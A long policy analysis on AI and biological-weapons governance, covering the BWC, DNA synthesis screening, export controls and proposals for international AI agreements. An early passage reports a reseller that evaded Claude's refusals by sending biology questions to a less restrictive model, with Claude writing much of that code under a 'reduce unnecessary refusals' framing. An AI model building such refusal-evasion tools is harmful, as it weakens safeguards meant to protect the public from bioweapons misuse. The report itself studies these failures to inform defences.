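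- Two researchers used Claude in state-supported work on toxins and venoms, largely for medical purposes. The classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. One of the two told Claude to keep the descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports.

Anthropic did not allege that any of these people intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, saw "chilling examples" in it. Anthropic, however, did not take the cases as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

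That restraint seems justified. Anthropic assessed intent partly from whether users hid their identity or location, but a scientist in a country where the company does not offer Claude has to hide their location to use it at all. Outsiders cannot weigh the rest of the evidence because Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, along with many of the biological details. It had good reason to, since publishing them could have exposed innocent people or helped an attacker. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative cautions more generally that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent.

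The cases are much better evidence about safeguards. After Anthropic banned the first reseller in May 2026, the operator returned within days. Its developers then built a feature that sent biology questions to a competitor's more permissive models to avoid Claude's refusals. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's restrictions had only moved the requests to another company. Anthropic concluded that classifiers are not enough for advanced biology and companies also need to verify who their users are. A common standard for these checks would be a natural subject for an international agreement.

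The existing reporting rules would have required companies to report little of this. Nobody died and no infrastructure failed, so the usual triggers in the EU code and California's law would not have applied. Anthropic told other AI companies and government authorities voluntarily. Both disclosures came less than two weeks before the Call for Control and two months before the Paris Call. The signatories of both calls could therefore have known that biological misuse was a practical problem when they drafted their clauses on incidents.

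Governments would need to take care when sharing such cases. Paxton points out that leaders tend to assume the worst of their rivals, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. If Washington told Beijing that Chinese virologists had used an American model in a worrying way, or the reverse, the warning could easily sound like an accusation of running a weapons programme. A report that described only the conduct and the missing safeguard would be easier for the other side to accept.

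### Specialised biological models

All these cases involved general-purpose chatbots or agents built on them. Specialised biological models produce new DNA sequences or protein structures instead of advice in ordinary language. This output is of little use to beginners but can save experts years of work.

In August 2026 a Stanford University team reported using a model of this kind to design a synthetic virus. Bettelheim and Owens describe this as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature. The virus infects bacteria, not people, and doctors hope to use such viruses against antibiotic-resistant infections. The result shows that an AI design can work as a living virus, which was still in doubt a few years ago. Designing a virus that spreads among humans would be much harder, and the result does not show that AI could do it.

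Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities warned earlier in 2026 that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. Chatbot safety methods do not transfer well to these models. A DNA model does not converse, so it cannot refuse a request as a chatbot can, and testers cannot question it in English. Developers can exclude dangerous data from training or restrict access to the model, but many are university groups that publish their models for others to build on.

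Rules for frontier models mostly miss these systems because they are too small and too narrow. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute, Stanford and others released in February 2025, is a good example. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations for each parameter and each unit of training data. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion units of DNA:

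6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

This is about a fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a forty-fifth of California's threshold of 10^26. Even a much larger DNA model would fall outside both laws, because they apply only to general-purpose models.

In October 2023 US President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the limit a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Evo 2, which was trained with about 22 times as many operations as the lower limit. A separate limit for biological models is easy to copy, but a model's training data probably matters more than the amount of computing used to train it. The limit would also catch harmless models, such as those for plant breeding, and miss small ones trained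 on especially dangerous data.

Some experts consider specialised systems the safer path for AI in biology. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, because it does one job and does not plan or act by itself. This is a good argument that such systems pose less risk of loss of control, but people could still misuse them. The distinction between specialised and general-purpose systems is also fading as agents learn to operate scientific software. A user who could not run a biological design tool alone may soon be able to ask a general-purpose agent to do it, and testing either system by itself would not show what the two can do together.

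*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological AI tools and biological data. An agreement could also treat the three separately. The Paris signatories did not define "frontier models", so they could still decide that their common evaluation framework also covers the most capable biological models, as the Bletchley wording on narrow AI would allow. They would then need the cooperation of universities and small laboratories, none of which signed.

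## The existing rules on biological weapons and dangerous biology

Universities and small laboratories have signed no major AI declaration, but already work under rules on dangerous biology. These rules come from a disarmament treaty, a Security Council resolution, export controls, health regulations and national laws, and no single body oversees them all. Different rules would apply as an attacker decided to build a biological weapon, gathered knowledge and materials, worked in a laboratory and released the agent. Doctors and health ministries would then have to notice the outbreak and work out that it was deliberate.

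### Intent: the 1972 convention and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also may not build weapons to deliver these agents or toxins or help anyone else obtain them, and they must impose the same ban on people under their jurisdiction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of such weapons in war.

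Because the ban depends on purpose, negotiators did not have to list every pathogen. It covers a new virus designed with AI as fully as it covers anthrax. The drawback is that the same sample can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

The treaty has 189 members, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). Israel, Egypt and Syria are among the countries outside it. The worst known violation was by a member, the Soviet Union, which helped to write the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and other members had no right to inspect the plant. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

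A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Russia complained to the Council in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and ten countries abstained. Even a well-founded complaint against one of the five permanent members would probably be vetoed.

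The Convention is mainly about states. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004, deals with terrorists and smugglers and binds every UN member, including those outside the Convention. Each country must make it a crime for non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must secure related materials and control their export, but each decides which measures are "appropriate" and "effective". A committee of the Council collects reports and arranges assistance. It cannot inspect laboratories or punish anyone, so a government can pass a good law and still lack the customs officers to enforce it.

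### Why plutonium is easier to check than a virus

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can add up a country's plutonium because plutonium does not multiply and making it takes a reactor. Stocks of microbes are harder to track because microbes reproduce. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes would have 2^48 descendants, or about 280 trillion, after a day if it did not run out of food or space. An inspector who measured a laboratory's stocks would therefore learn little about how much it could hold a few days later.

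Biological weapons can also be made with ordinary equipment. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that earlier efforts to restrict these weapons even considered rules for breweries, because brewing equipment can produce them. Vaccine factories are an even harder case because they routinely grow and purify microbes. Lewis adds that checking from a distance is difficult without the other state's consent.

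According to Prior, governments have also resisted creating an inspection body because they fear that inspectors would expose the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. Fear of exposing secrets cannot be the whole explanation, because the chemical industry also has secrets and accepts inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But those inspectors can look for particular substances, often in large amounts, whereas a biological inspector may find the same organism in a weapons laboratory and a vaccine laboratory.

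Iraq is the best test of what determined inspectors can do. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN teams had far more access than any treaty would normally give them, yet Iraq did not admit to having produced biological weapons until 1995. Its main production site, Al Hakam, was disguised as an animal feed factory. Import records were important in exposing the programme because they showed that Iraq had bought tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Verification can therefore work if inspectors see purchase records and return repeatedly, but few governments would accept such intrusive inspections unless they had just lost a war.

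### The failed protocol and the working group

From 1995 to 2001 the Convention's members negotiated a binding protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and allow visits to them. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and business secrets at risk. The first objection was partly right, since a visitor could easily miss a small hidden programme, but regular visits would have made a cover story like Al Hakam's harder to maintain. Members now rely on annual declarations, which nobody checks on site and many governments do not file.

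In 2022, the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a consensus-based working group on seven subjects, including verification, scientific developments and national laws. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, officials counted 93.5% of the draft report as agreed, either formally or in informal talks, by the end of the August 2026 session.

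The group was further from success than that figure suggests, because the remaining text contained some of the oldest disputes. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon, while some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals. The United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification, and Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions. If members do not accept the whole report, their agreement on individual paragraphs lapses.

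The draft would create a body of scientific advisers who report every year. This would be a real gain, because the Convention's members otherwise hold a full review only about every five years, and the group's chair opened the August session by citing new viruses that researchers had designed with AI. The draft would only set up another group to continue discussing verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also found that most of the progress was on the science body, and doubted whether it was enough to finish on time.

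The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether to move the work to another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol.

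### Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected because the United States had opposed verification schemes for more than two decades. Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House published no plan, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench.

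The follow-up came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, where Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The Trench reports that the United States submitted no working paper on the idea. CBW Events' fairly detailed account of the American interventions in August 2026 mentions no AI verification proposal.

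Software could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers and equipment purchases, and might detect the kind of mismatch that exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. But it could analyse only public records and what governments chose to share. Members would still have to agree on who may visit a flagged site, which they failed to do in 2001.

### Knowledge and research

The Biological Weapons Convention does not stop scientists from publishing their methods, but export controls occasionally do. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending an American journal his paper on the spread of bird flu between mammals. Such cases are rare because these controls normally exempt basic research and information that is already public.

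Governments have more influence over research before it begins, mainly through funding. In May 2024 the United States issued a policy for reviewing experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Trump ordered a replacement a year later. By August 2026, officials had published neither the replacement nor a promised strategy for research without federal funding, according to the Belfer Center (2026) at Harvard. The earlier policies had largely not covered such research.

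AI developers' own thresholds and filters now also control access to knowledge. The US government has added little to these controls for biology. The Belfer Center notes that the voluntary review of new models that Trump ordered in June 2026 covers only cyber security risks.

Controls on knowledge can also harm public health, which depends on scientists sharing virus samples and genetic sequences quickly. A security rule that slowed access to sequences could delay the next vaccine. Governments adopted a Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Organization (WHO) in May 2025 but postponed the terms for sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines. They were still negotiating those terms in September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026).

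### Materials and equipment

The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials and equipment. Australia convened the first meeting in 1985 after Iraq made chemical weapons with imported supplies. The group's 42 member countries and the European Union agree on lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment, including larger fermenters and some DNA synthesisers, and each requires licences to export these items under its own law. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving a similar sale.

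The arrangement is informal, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it. Its lists do not apply to domestic sales. Some developing countries see it as a club that keeps useful technology from them, and this complaint is part of the dispute over exports in Geneva. The Belfer Center reports that the Trump administration dropped planned export controls on the weights of advanced AI models but kept controls on certain DNA synthesis tools and software.

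An attacker who orders DNA within their own country would face synthesis screening if the supplier is careful. The supplier uses software to compare the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the sequence, and they can refuse the order or report it to the authorities. Large suppliers began screening orders voluntarily years ago, but screening costs money and a less careful competitor can skip it.

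| Place | Latest step | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026, fully in force in October 2027 | Suppliers that want to sell to recipients of federal life-science funding |
| European Union | The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 | Suppliers on the EU market, if the European Parliament and member states adopt the proposal |
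| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |

The American policy is strict for those it covers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a supplier must use NIST-tested software to check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance.

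Privately funded laboratories and individuals are outside the policy, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would extend the screening requirement to all suppliers. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*, 王 (2026) quotes several American specialists on other weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new synthesisers, not the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out.

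Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This is plausible for companies that sell to American universities, but the rules would not affect foreign suppliers with no such customers, and an attacker could order from one of them.

Worldwide coverage is therefore important. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. Even if they reach this target, up to a fifth of suppliers might not do both, so they also want governments and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers are lax.

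### Laboratory work

No international body routinely inspects laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, except for the two that keep the last official stocks of smallpox virus. WHO teams regularly inspect both, one in the United States and one in Russia. The WHO's laboratory guidance is not binding, and countries decide whether to make it law.

National rules vary widely. Canada licenses both public and private laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, while in some countries a private laboratory may face little oversight. Licensing does not stop a trusted insider. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. Such a person already has the knowledge, material and equipment,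 so export controls and synthesis screening would not hinder them.

Accidents are more common than attacks, though usually much less harmful. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the number of people attempting advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that work at the edge of standard safety rules. Most of these people would mean no harm, so a ban on weapons would not cover them if they accidentally released a pathogen, and safety inspectors might not know their laboratories exist.

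### Release and detection

Once people fall ill, the main rules are the WHO's International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries. A government must assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours and, if it could become an international emergency, notify the WHO within the next 24. The duty applies whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate, so a government doesn't have to prove an attack before notifying the WHO. The WHO can also ask a government to confirm news reports of an outbreak.

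The regulations do not penalise countries for failing to report an outbreak, and a country that reports early may face travel and trade bans as a result. Poor countries may lack the laboratories to recognise a new disease. American support has also weakened. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and in July it rejected the latest amendments to the regulations.

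Discovering that an outbreak was deliberate can take much longer than detecting the outbreak. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first suspected poor hygiene among the restaurant workers, and learned of the attack about a year later, after the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers. A government that suspects an attack can ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The UN has no standing biological inspectorate, so the Secretary-General would have to assemble a team from experts nominated by governments.

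### Which gaps AI makes worse

The Soviet programme, the anthrax letters and the Oregon attack all happened without modern AI, and the weaknesses behind them would remain even without frontier models. AI matters most where the existing rules rely on expertise being scarce or dangerous sequences being recognisable.

| Gap | Without AI | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Convention has no inspectors | States can hide programmes, as the Soviet Union did | Small, though AI could speed up a hidden programme |
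| Few rules cover published knowledge | Readers need training to use what they find | Larger, because a model can explain methods and correct mistakes |
| Some suppliers do not screen DNA orders | Buyers with the right skills can exploit this | Larger, if more people acquire those skills |
| Screening software looks for known dangers | New designs are rare and take experts a long time | Much larger, because design tools can produce unfamiliar sequences |
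| Small laboratories escape oversight | Accidents happen, mostly with limited harm | Larger, because more people attempt ambitious experiments |
| Attacks can look like natural outbreaks | Investigators may need months | Unclear, since AI could help both attackers and investigators |

The effect on knowledge is the most disputed, because the 2025 trial with novices found little benefit from the models of that time. The effect on screening software does not depend on whether AI helps novices. This software largely checks for sequences that resemble known threats. An AI tool may design a protein that behaves like a known toxin but has a different sequence, so a supplier could follow every rule and still ship it.

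NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes one possible response, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. It puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated protein designs, without making the proteins work less well, so that a DNA supplier could recognise where an order came from. It is still a proof of concept, and it would help only with tools whose developers had added the watermark. Anyone who can modify an open tool could probably leave it out. Suppliers would therefore still need software that can predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, and customer checks for the cases the software gets wrong.

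## Should AI agreements extend to biosecurity?

A DNA supplier that checks its orders and customers carefully helps protect people in every country, but no major AI declaration so far asks suppliers to do this. Those who want AI agreements to cover biosecurity mostly have these checks, known as synthesis screening, in mind, though some would add laboratories and outbreak monitoring. Critics rarely object to screening itself, but they doubt that AI negotiations are the right way to get it or that governments would agree to anything worthwhile.

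### Physical checks for when model safeguards fail

Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that an attacker who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model still needs physical materials, which gives governments a second chance to stop the attack. He adds that many developers abroad have not matched the efforts of OpenAI and Anthropic. He wants American allies to agree on common standards for assessing and reporting risky work in commercial laboratories, and also to seek China's cooperation.

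A hypothetical example shows how much depends on screening. Suppose safeguards on AI models stop nine in ten attempts to get dangerous help, and suppliers stop eight in ten dangerous orders. If these failures are independent, two attempts in 100 get past both (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). Once attackers can use an equally capable model without safeguards, 20 in 100 get through, and if suppliers also don't screen, all of them do. Real attackers would look for the least careful supplier, so the result depends heavily on how many suppliers screen orders.

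Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, wants governments to agree in advance on what should make them act. In 2023, bird flu infected a Cambodian man and killed his daughter. Panjabi advised against alerting President Biden at once, because his team had already decided that the sign of an emergency would be sustained spread between people. He proposes three similar triggers for AI and biology:

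- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve an experimental problem that used to require expert judgement.
- Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

Panjabi pairs the triggers with independent testing of models, watermarks for tracing biological designs, and wider screening. These measures would mostly help governments notice a trigger, and governments would still have to agree on a response. DNA suppliers and laboratories would see some of the evidence before any AI developer did, which is a good reason to involve them.

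Hart (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman signed an open letter asking Congress to close a gap in the rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. AI companies have an interest in this, since screening DNA orders puts part of the cost of safety on another industry. Researchers without that interest have reached similar conclusions. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop et al., 2026) arranges possible measures by the steps an attacker would take and combines safeguards on models with controls on materials and checks before DNA synthesis.

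A country can require screening under its own law, but an attacker can evade that law by ordering from a country that doesn't require it. The argument from open weights is therefore a strong reason for an international rule on screening, but it does not show whether that rule belongs in an AI agreement or a separate one.

### Leaders and companies already in the room

One reason to have AI negotiators take on biosecurity is that leaders listen to them. Fluegel describes the Biological Weapons Convention as heavily under-resourced and, in practice, "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". AI meetings, by contrast, attract presidents, prime ministers and the heads of the companies whose models raise the biosecurity concern.

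In September 2026, Amodei asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He also asked for ways to verify what models can do and for common testing standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The ban alone would change little for states, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids biological weapons however they are made. It could still be useful if governments attached duties for AI developers, whom the Convention does not bind. Amodei's proposal is also narrower than fully extending AI agreements to biosecurity, since a ban on misusing AI would not require anyone to screen DNA orders.

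Leaders' attention does not last, however. NTI welcomed Trump's 2025 speech on an AI verification system because it made biological weapons a priority for a head of state, but little followed. Specialists have to finish the negotiations that leaders start, and many of the specialists who know the biological disputes work on the Convention in Geneva. Including AI companies also does little for screening unless DNA suppliers join them.

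### What rivals have in common

Governments that distrust each other can still agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons. The Diplomat (2024) suggested that the United States and China start cooperating on AI by addressing the threat of chemical and biological weapons, partly because both had suffered in the Covid-19 pandemic. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, analysts quoted in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* still saw AI-designed biological weapons as a concern that Xi and Trump shared.

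Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously, is a precedent. Even a government with a secret weapons programme has reason to support a rule that keeps biological weapons from terrorists, because it too would be harmed if a terrorist group started an epidemic.

Andrew Weber, the former Pentagon official who reviewed Anthropic's misuse report, draws the opposite conclusion from the rivalry. He told The New York Times that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, and that the United States must therefore keep their researchers from accessing the most capable models. All three governments deny having such programmes. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, does not expect Beijing to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls.

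Both objections are reasonable when the proposal is to share models or sensitive test results. They are much weaker against a promise by each government to make its own DNA suppliers screen orders. Keeping that promise reveals no secrets, and each side benefits from the other's screening even if one of them is violating the Convention. Screening would not stop a state programme, which could make its own DNA, so governments share an interest only in measures against small groups.

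### James Lewis's case against a new agreement

Lewis considers the recent calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons unrealistic. In August 2026 he set three conditions for any agreement on AI. The parties must perceive the same threat, all want to act on it, and keep the number of participants small.

He argues that the Cold War met the first condition because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI has produced no comparable shared fear. On the second condition, he found China and Russia unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and he thought China believed it could manage those risks without pausing development. He also thinks the United States has lost the habit of negotiating formal agreements with its opponents.

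Lewis then turns to the weapons themselves. Because so much biological equipment is dual-use, he expects controls to be either ineffective or too restrictive. He recalls that in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after misreading satellite images and soil samples. (American officials actually suspected the plant of helping to make chemical weapons, but the example still shows how easily a government can mistake a medicine factory for something else.)

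He claims that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use". They are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side, which he thinks is why almost nobody has used them. AI makes it easier to design a sophisticated weapon, but he thinks it doesn't change the practical difficulties of using one or the reasons not to. He would therefore ask what needs to be added to existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention. He discusses two possible forms of new commitment, a political pledge and thresholds for what models can do.

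Lewis's first condition is too strict. Governments opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in 1972 without first experiencing a biological crisis. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them. If these weapons are as hard to use as Lewis believes, states lose little by restricting them, which should make agreement easier. The drawback is that governments that cared little about the weapons did not insist on inspections.

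His second condition has since been partly met. Less than a month after he wrote, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. This shows that China was willing to talk, though it is far from a treaty on biology.

Lewis's history is also incomplete. The only uses of biological weapons he acknowledges are in a salad bar and a subway car. He omits the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War, when aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas. The best-known subway attack, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1995, used sarin, which is a chemical weapon. But the Japanese army also reportedly infected thousands of its own soldiers in China, as one would expect from Lewis's argument.

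Experts disagree about the claim that matters most, that biological weapons are easy to create. Participants in a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found no good explanation for how rarely anyone has used these weapons, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Biosecurity 2026* (2026). They thought the technical barriers seemed low and the taboo against using the weapons might be stronger than people assume. CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, argues instead that terrorists and cults have tried repeatedly but had limited success because such weapons are complicated to build and use. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993, it used a strain meant for animal vaccines and made nobody seriously ill.

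If biological weapons are easy to make, AI adds little danger, and people are safe because hardly anyone wants to use them. If they are hard to make, people are safe partly because few have the necessary skills, and AI could help more people acquire them. The evidence suggests that making these weapons is easy for a state with good laboratories and hard for almost everyone else. Aum Shinrikyo failed, and so did most of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial, with or without AI.

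Sources also disagree about how much AI has changed this. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* cites a US National Academies finding that AI-enabled biological tools "do not necessarily reduce the bottlenecks" between a digital design and a physical organism. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which also covers chatbots, reports that language models can now give meaningful guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. If so, Lewis is wrong that AI helps only with design.

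Lewis's point about disincentives applies mainly to governments, which have populations to protect and can expect retaliation. A cult that wants to end the world may not mind infecting its own members. He therefore has a good case against a new treaty on states' weapons, but a much weaker one against checks meant to stop small groups.

### Paxton on rivalry and biological intentions

Nathan Paxton is more concerned with states. In a commentary published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative on 24 September 2026, the day of the summit between Trump and Xi, he argues that a government's interest in biological weapons depends on its wider aims, such as security, prestige or the survival of the regime. If competition over AI changes those aims, it can also change the government's intentions regarding biological weapons, even when nothing has changed in the laboratory.

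Paxton's example is how the American debate may look from Beijing. Politicians and company leaders in the United States call for keeping the lead in AI and locking China out, while some leading figures put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10–25%. China could see its exclusion from such a technology as a threat, whatever reassurances Washington gives, and might then also revise its view of American intentions in biology. The result would be a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another and both end up arming. Paxton relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their perceptions more than on objective facts.

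The Soviet programme offers some support for this. Ken Alibek, one of its former deputy heads, later wrote that he had been convinced the Americans had a secret programme too. However, Paxton is describing something that could happen, and he does not claim that China has changed its intentions.

If he is right, an AI agreement could reduce biological danger without mentioning biology. Regular talks, warnings about incidents and some mutual testing would give each side less reason to assume the worst. A badly designed extension to biosecurity could increase that danger. If an American-led group decided which Chinese laboratories could use the best models, Beijing might see this as the exclusion that worries Paxton. Weber's proposal carries the same risk, because denying access might slow a hostile weapons programme but also strengthen the case for having one. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*,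 an essay collection to which Paxton contributed, explores other ways to influence states, such as shaping their intentions and making attackers easier to identify.

### An existing treaty with different members

People who work on the Biological Weapons Convention could object that biology already has its own forum, so AI should be a subject in biological talks and AI negotiators do not need to write biological rules of their own. Two sets of rules might define the same danger differently, and a government could use progress in one forum as an excuse for delay in the other. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks, along with threats to agriculture and materiel.

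In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, brought 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste to rehearse how scientific advisers to the Biological Weapons Convention might work, using AI as the test subject. AI institutes could hire biologists, but they would find it harder to reproduce decades of experience with arguments about exports, laboratory secrets and verification.

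The design of the Biological Weapons Convention limits what these experts can achieve through it. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2025) reports on a workshop with experts in AI and biosecurity, and RAND concludes from the same project that prohibitions such as the Convention are not well suited to the challenges of AI. Giordano's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) argues that treaties built for state weapons programmes do not fit technology that is now widely distributed. Negotiating AI agreements under the Convention would involve more experienced diplomats, but there would be very few ways to check compliance because the Convention has no inspectors.

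Membership is another obstacle. The Convention has 189 members, as Prior notes, while the Dutch list for the Paris Call had nine states. The United States and China belong to the Convention but were not on the Paris list. Both have large DNA suppliers, so a screening rule agreed only by the Paris signatories would leave out much of the industry. The Convention's membership is not right for screening either, because companies cannot join it. A screening agreement needs the countries where suppliers operate, and preferably the suppliers too.

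### How much medicine would suffer

Most people affected by biological controls are doing legitimate work. Suppose suppliers receive a million legitimate orders and ten malicious ones in a year. Their software catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate orders. Staff must then review 10,009 orders, of which fewer than one in 1,000 is malicious. If each review takes an hour, this would occupy about six full-time staff across the industry for a year. These numbers are invented, but if the real workload is similarly small, the main drawback of screening may be the delay for scientists whose orders are flagged. Better software would reduce that delay.

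Restrictions on data could have much greater drawbacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled attacks in August 2026, including protection for some biological tools and datasets. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that biological data is open because scientists use it to make discoveries and save lives. Restricting it could slow their work. Guerra suggests tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the datasets most vulnerable to misuse.

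Someone would then have to decide who is legitimate. A well-known university could prove its legitimacy easily, but a new laboratory in a poor country might not be able to, even if it was studying a local outbreak. The medical objection is fairly weak against synthesis screening but strong against broad limits on data. An agreement that included both would expose screening, the easier measure, to the objections against data limits.

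### GovAI's case for including accidents

GovAI wants policymakers to pay more attention to biosafety, which deals with accidents. Laboratory accidents have happened in both ordinary research and secret weapons programmes. GovAI is especially concerned about hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that may attempt ambitious experiments because of AI.

Measures against accidents can also help to prevent misuse. Staff who report near misses may reveal unauthorised work, and a laboratory that keeps track of its samples makes both theft and accidental exposure less likely. GovAI recommends four steps:

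- People who want access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities should first have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
- A central registry should collect AI-related biological incidents and near misses, using common categories.
- Insurers, investors and research funders should consider biosafety when they decide whom to support.
- Self-driving laboratories, where software and robots run experiments, should follow containment standards that include conditions for stopping.

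The first two would fit easily into an AI agreement because they concern model access and incident reporting. The registry would also partly fill the biological gap in the Paris signatories' clause on incidents. Insurance and research funding are mostly national matters.

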